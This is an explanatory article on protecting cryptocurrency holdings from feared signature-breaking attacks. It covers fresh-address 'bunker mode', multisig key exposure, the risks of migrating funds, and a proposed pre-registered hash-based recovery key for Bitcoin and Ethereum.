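| Moment | Ether at A | Ether at B | Public keys that outsiders can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 4 | 0 | None |
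| Both transactions are waiting in the mempool | 4 | 0 | A's |
| Both are in a block | 0 | Just under 3 | A's |
| A week later, a thief works out A's private key | 0 | Just under 3 | A's |

After a week of work, the thief finds the account empty. If Alice had skipped the second transaction, it would have held nearly 3 ether. This is why Drake wanted users to move their remaining balance after every payment, ideally in the same block, according to Wise.

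Ethereum processes an account's transactions in order. If Alice pays Dave and then moves the rest of her money in a second transaction, the second can get stuck because its fee is too low. Her remaining money then stays at an address whose key is exposed until she notices. Since 2025 Ethereum has let ordinary accounts combine several steps in one transaction, so Alice can make the payment and move the rest together if her wallet supports it. Bitcoin has always allowed a single transaction to pay Dave and send the change to a new address. But if the old address holds several deposits, a Bitcoin wallet may spend only one of them, which leaves the others exposed.

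Alice also has to stop using A. If her employer keeps paying her salary there, a new balance builds up at the address with the exposed key. She has to transfer any digital dollars or other tokens at A separately, and leave some ether there until the end to pay the fees.

None of this helps if an attack takes seconds, because a thief could send a competing transaction with a higher fee while Alice's was still waiting. Alice could send her transactions directly to a block builder instead of broadcasting them, but she would have to trust the builder, who could see her public key before anyone else.

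Alice will also have to sign once more to move her money to a safer signature scheme when one exists. Drake acknowledged that "exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography", which Bitcoin and Ethereum don't yet offer to ordinary accounts. If attacks become fast before they do, the signature that takes her out of bunker mode will put her money at risk. Nine Bitcoin developers plan to draft proposals for a post-quantum signature scheme and related changes by the end of January 2027, according to Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network’s Cryptography Is ‘No Longer Comfortably*. Those drafts would only begin the process of giving holders a safer scheme.

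### Exposure without a payment

Signed messages and payments on other blockchains also expose a public key, so Alice has to keep her savings at an address she never connects to anything.

Drake suggested taking every new address from the same seed phrase, which is convenient but has a weakness. Many wallets can export an extended public key, which lets an accounting or portfolio app list all of a user's addresses without being able to spend from them. Anyone who has this key can compute the public keys behind those addresses, including the fresh ones. In the most common arrangement, anyone who also has one of the private keys can calculate the others. A thief who had Alice's extended public key and broke the key of her empty address A could then take the money at B.

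Some wallets separate accounts in a way that prevents this. Otherwise, a holder who has shared an extended public key with a company or an app needs a new seed phrase for any address meant to stay hidden. The new phrase needs its own backup, which makes the move harder.

### Approvals for a multisig

On Ethereum, a multisig is usually a program that holds the money and lists its owners' addresses. Safe is the most widely used. BitDegree's *Vitalik Buterin Warns* reports that Buterin keeps his own crypto in a Safe multisig and considers lost access as concerning as hacks. The program has no private key of its own, so to rob it by breaking signatures, a thief needs the private keys of as many owners as must approve a transaction.

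Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe share a wallet that needs two approvals, and none of them has signed anything before. Alice approves a payment on Monday and Ben on Thursday. If Alice sends her approval as a blockchain transaction, outsiders can compute her public key from Monday onward. If she instead signs off-chain, she doesn't broadcast her signature. Ben adds his on Thursday, and someone submits both together.

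| How they approve | Alice's public key is exposed | Ben's public key is exposed | Chloe's public key is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, as blockchain transactions | Monday | Thursday | Not by this payment |
| Ethereum, off-chain and submitted together | Thursday | Thursday | Not by this payment |
| Bitcoin, from an ordinary bc1q multisig | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday |

Bitcoin multisigs normally collect signatures off-chain already. But the first payment must reveal the wallet's full spending rule, which contains all three public keys, so it exposes Chloe's key even though she didn't sign it.

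For an Ethereum multisig, off-chain approval shortens the exposure of Alice's key by three days. If the group abandons the payment, neither key becomes public. Any account can submit the signatures and pay the fee, so the owners' accounts never have to send a transaction. This is consistent with Buterin's advice to reduce exposure without moving money, but the reasoning is based on how the wallets work and isn't his.

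Off-chain signatures aren't necessarily private. Safe's standard app uploads each signature to a server so that the other owners can find it, and outsiders have generally been able to look up those records. Owners who want to hide their public keys until the payment have to share the signatures among themselves.

By Thursday evening, two public keys are on the blockchain either way. A thief needs two private keys to take the rest of the money, which is still in the wallet. Safe lets owners replace keys without moving funds, so the transaction that pays Dave can also replace Alice's and Ben's addresses with fresh ones. This does the same job as sending change to a new address but leaves the main balance where it was, so it is the better routine for a large Ethereum treasury. The owners still have to check the new addresses carefully, since two wrong ones could lock them out.

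Requiring more approvals adds only a little protection against this kind of attack. At a week per key, a wallet that needs three approvals would take three weeks to break. Many custodians don't get even that benefit because they use threshold signatures, which show a single public key on the blockchain, so a thief has to break only that one.

### How much is exposed

The analytics firm Glassnode counted 6.26 million bitcoin behind exposed public keys in October 2026, about 31% of all bitcoin in existence. Of these, 4.33 million were exposed because their owners had reused addresses and 1.94 million because of the address format (figures are rounded). Babbush and colleagues had counted about 6.9 million in the spring, but the gap doesn't show that holders moved 600,000 bitcoin to safety, because differences in method could explain it.

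Owners of the 4.33 million coins could hide their public keys today with software they already have. The 1.94 million include the early coins attributed to Satoshi and others whose owners have probably died or lost their private keys, and nobody else can move those.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that the thousand richest Ethereum accounts with exposed keys hold about 20.5 million ether. At $1,435, the price Halvorsen gives for 7 December, that averages about $29 million per account. Address reuse is more deeply built into Ethereum than into Bitcoin, because people use one account for everything and attach names, permissions and loans to it.

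A thief also has to cover his costs. An attack that needed about 1,900 graphics processors for a week, the scale Drake's definition of a break implies, would cost roughly $640,000 per key if each processor rented for $2 an hour. At that price, the average account on the Ethereum list would be well worth attacking, but Alice's 4 ether, worth less than $6,000, would not be. This cost protects small holders better than the early bitcoin that Drake called Satoshi's shield does, but not permanently, because computing gets cheaper and known methods let an attacker share some of the work among many keys on the same curve.

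### What goes wrong when people move money

Buterin attributed more of his losses to "botched migrations" than to hacks. He is an unusual example, since he has far more technical knowledge than most holders and has probably experimented far more, but the ways people lose money when moving funds are well documented.

People send funds to the wrong address. In December 2025, someone moving about $50 million in digital dollars first successfully sent a small test payment. A thief then sent the victim a tiny payment from an address that looked almost the same as the intended one. The victim copied the thief's address from the transaction history and sent the rest of the money there. A test payment is good practice, but it only protects senders who reuse the address they tested.

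Another risk of moving funds is that the new wallet's backup may not work. People usually test a new wallet by sending it a small amount and then spending it, but spending from a fresh address exposes its public key. A better test is to restore the written seed phrase on a second secure device and check that it shows the same address, which confirms that the backup works without signing anything.

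Phishing is more effective when people feel rushed. In September 2023 a hacker took over Buterin's X account and posted a link to a supposedly free digital collectible. People who connected their wallets lost about $690,000, Fortune reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023). A message from the same account telling everyone to move their funds to a quantum-safe wallet that night would probably have worked better. Scam Sniffer, a company that tracks such thefts, counted losses of about $494 million in 2024 and $84 million in 2025 from sites that trick people into signing away their tokens.

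Moving funds to a new address leaves behind the permissions and rights attached to the old one. Many apps have standing permission to take tokens from a user's address. Those permissions don't cover tokens moved to a new address, but they still apply to tokens that arrive at the old one later. Rights are easier to forget, since the old address may control a smart contract, receive tokens that unlock next year or be where a validator's deposit will be paid out. To change that payout address, a staker has to withdraw the validator and deposit again.

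The new wallet may also have a worse flaw than the old one. In July 2017 thieves took about 153,000 ether from multisigs made by the company Parity, which then released a repaired version. That version had a different flaw, which a user triggered in November, apparently by accident. This permanently froze about 514,000 ether in wallets created since the repair, more than three times the amount stolen in July.

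Large, expert organisations plan better, but they also attract more skilled thieves. In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in ether during a routine transfer from its offline multisig. Attackers had altered the web page its staff used, so the staff approved a different transaction from the one on their screens. Drake wants exchanges to move first, and they have the most reason to, but they would be wise not to announce the date.

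Conor Grogan, a director at Coinbase, estimated in July 2025 that user errors and faulty contracts had permanently trapped at least 913,000 ether, about 0.8% of the supply. His count excludes ether whose owners lost their private keys. These figures don't give the chance that a particular transfer will fail, because nobody counts the successful ones.

To compare Drake's advice with Buterin's, suppose that one careful transfer in 1,000 ends in disaster (a made-up rate). A holder who moves savings once to a fresh address takes a 0.1% risk, which is reasonable even if the chance of an attack is small. A holder who pays someone every week and moves the rest to another fresh address each time takes a risk of about 5% a year. Drake's routine therefore suits money that rarely moves. For everyday spending, keeping a small balance in an ordinary account is safer, even though its key is exposed.

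A mass migration would also take time. Jamie Pont and colleagues at the University of Kent estimated in 2024 that moving every bitcoin holding to quantum-safe addresses would use the network's entire capacity for at least 76 days. Moving only the exposed coins would take less time, but in a sudden rush people would still bid against one another for block space.

### Safe coins in a collapsing market

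Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, at first called Drake's warning sober. He then objected that coins in a bunker would be safe but worthless if thieves stole everyone else's coins and sold them.

How far this is true depends on the speed of the attack. If each key took a week to break, a thief working through Satoshi's addresses on a single cluster would get 50 bitcoin a week, worth about $2.3 million, which the market could easily absorb. Breaking into a large exchange wallet would get him thousands of times as much at once. Drake's request that the biggest holders go first therefore partly answers Qureshi, because it would protect the wallets large enough to flood the market if stolen. If an attack took minutes and many people could run it, millions of bitcoin could go on sale in a short time, and individual caution would do little to protect the price.

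The price could also collapse before thieves had sold much, because proof that anyone's private key can be calculated would lead many people to sell. But a holder can't prevent that panic by leaving coins exposed, and keeping coins that have lost most of their value is still better than having them stolen. Qureshi's objection shows that bunker mode isn't enough to save a currency, but not that individuals should leave their coins exposed.

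Migration would also have limits even if everyone cooperated. Emptying all the reused addresses would cut Glassnode's figure from 6.26 million bitcoin to 1.94 million, still nearly a tenth of the supply. Only a change in Bitcoin's rules could keep thieves from spending the coins whose owners are gone.

### A recovery key registered in advance

Qureshi wants blockchains to prepare for a failure while their signatures still work. Writing as hosseeb (2026), in *Dragonfly：AI 或加速密码学风险，区块链需要提前设计恢复模式*, he argued in late November for designing a recovery mode in advance. His proposal relies on a hash-based recovery key that owners register before anything goes wrong. In outline, such a system could work like this:

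1. Alice creates a hash-based key pair and stores the private half offline.
2. She uses her present key to sign a statement naming the new public key as the recovery key for her account, and registers it.
3. She goes on making ordinary payments with ECDSA.
4. If someone breaks the curve, the network stops accepting ECDSA signatures and lets Alice control her account with the recovery key.

Hash-based signatures are long, but Alice would need one only in an emergency, so their length hardly matters. Her money also stays where it is, which avoids most of the risks of moving it. Unlike a fresh address, the recovery key would still protect her after thousands of payments.

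Alice has to register her recovery key before the curve is broken, because afterwards a thief could calculate her current private key and register a recovery key of his own. The network would therefore need to keep the first registration unless the recovery key is used to change it. It would also need a cut-off date for accounts with no registration, which is hard to choose because the first people to break the curve may keep it secret.

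Registration could also undo the protection of a fresh address, because Alice has to sign the statement, which reveals her public key. She could avoid this by publishing only a hash of the signed statement combined with a secret random number. The blockchain would record when the hash appeared, and she would reveal the statement only if the network switched to recovery. A Merkle tree could combine millions of people's hashes into one blockchain entry, so registering could be cheap.

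Someone would have to decide when to switch. A false alarm would stop ordinary payments for everyone who had not registered, while a late decision would give thieves time to steal funds before the switch. Developers could place a reward behind a public key whose private key nobody knows and treat a withdrawal as proof of a break, but a patient thief would avoid detection by leaving the reward alone and stealing from exchanges instead.

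The hardest problem, and the least technical, is probably what to do about the many people who will never register, including the dead and those who don't follow the news. The network could freeze their coins indefinitely, which would support the price but might take property from living owners, or leave them for thieves, which would bring back Qureshi's original objection. Ethereum faced a smaller version of this choice in 2016, when its developers changed the rules to reverse the theft of about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Opponents kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

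FintecDaily's *加密货币要进「掩体模式」？* (2026) lists an emergency rollback among the available defences. A rollback would return the ledger to its state before the thefts, but it would also cancel honest payments made since then, and an exchange that had already paid out dollars for stolen coins couldn't get that money back. A recovery key is better because it lets the network tell owners from thieves. Without one, a rollback would return the coins to accounts that thieves could empty again.

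Defenders of migration can answer that it needs no vote, new rules or agreement about abandoned coins. Alice can use a fresh address now, whereas a recovery system might take years. She could also use both. The two measures compete mainly for developers' attention, which favours Qureshi's proposal because holders can move to fresh addresses without developers' help.

### Whether the advice changed in December

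Buterin warned about validators in his posts of 6 December, but Torpey's account of the posts includes no new instructions for wallet holders. Buterin said developers had spent five weeks reworking Ethereum's roadmap to adopt hash-based cryptography "as soon as practically possible".

The Ethereum Foundation's warning to Tornado Cash users the same day is consistent with his October advice, because hiding a public key doesn't protect deposits in the pools. The Foundation allowed several weeks, but many users acted sooner. According to Torpey, more than 5,000 ether, worth about $7.4 million, left the two largest pools within about three hours.

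Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, complained that the Foundation's warning "names no attack, no cost, no security level", though he accepted that warning users was legitimate. Holders deciding whether to move their funds have the same difficulty, because they can estimate the chance of making a mistake but have almost no basis for estimating the chance of an attack. Telling people not to panic is reasonable when the danger is uncertain and haste has known risks, though FintecDaily had found it slightly contradictory in October that Drake and Buterin sounded an alarm and then gave that advice.

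Withdrawing money from Tornado Cash to a well-known address would reveal the link that the service was supposed to hide. A fresh address protects the user's privacy, as Nakamoto intended in 2008, and also keeps the new public key hidden.
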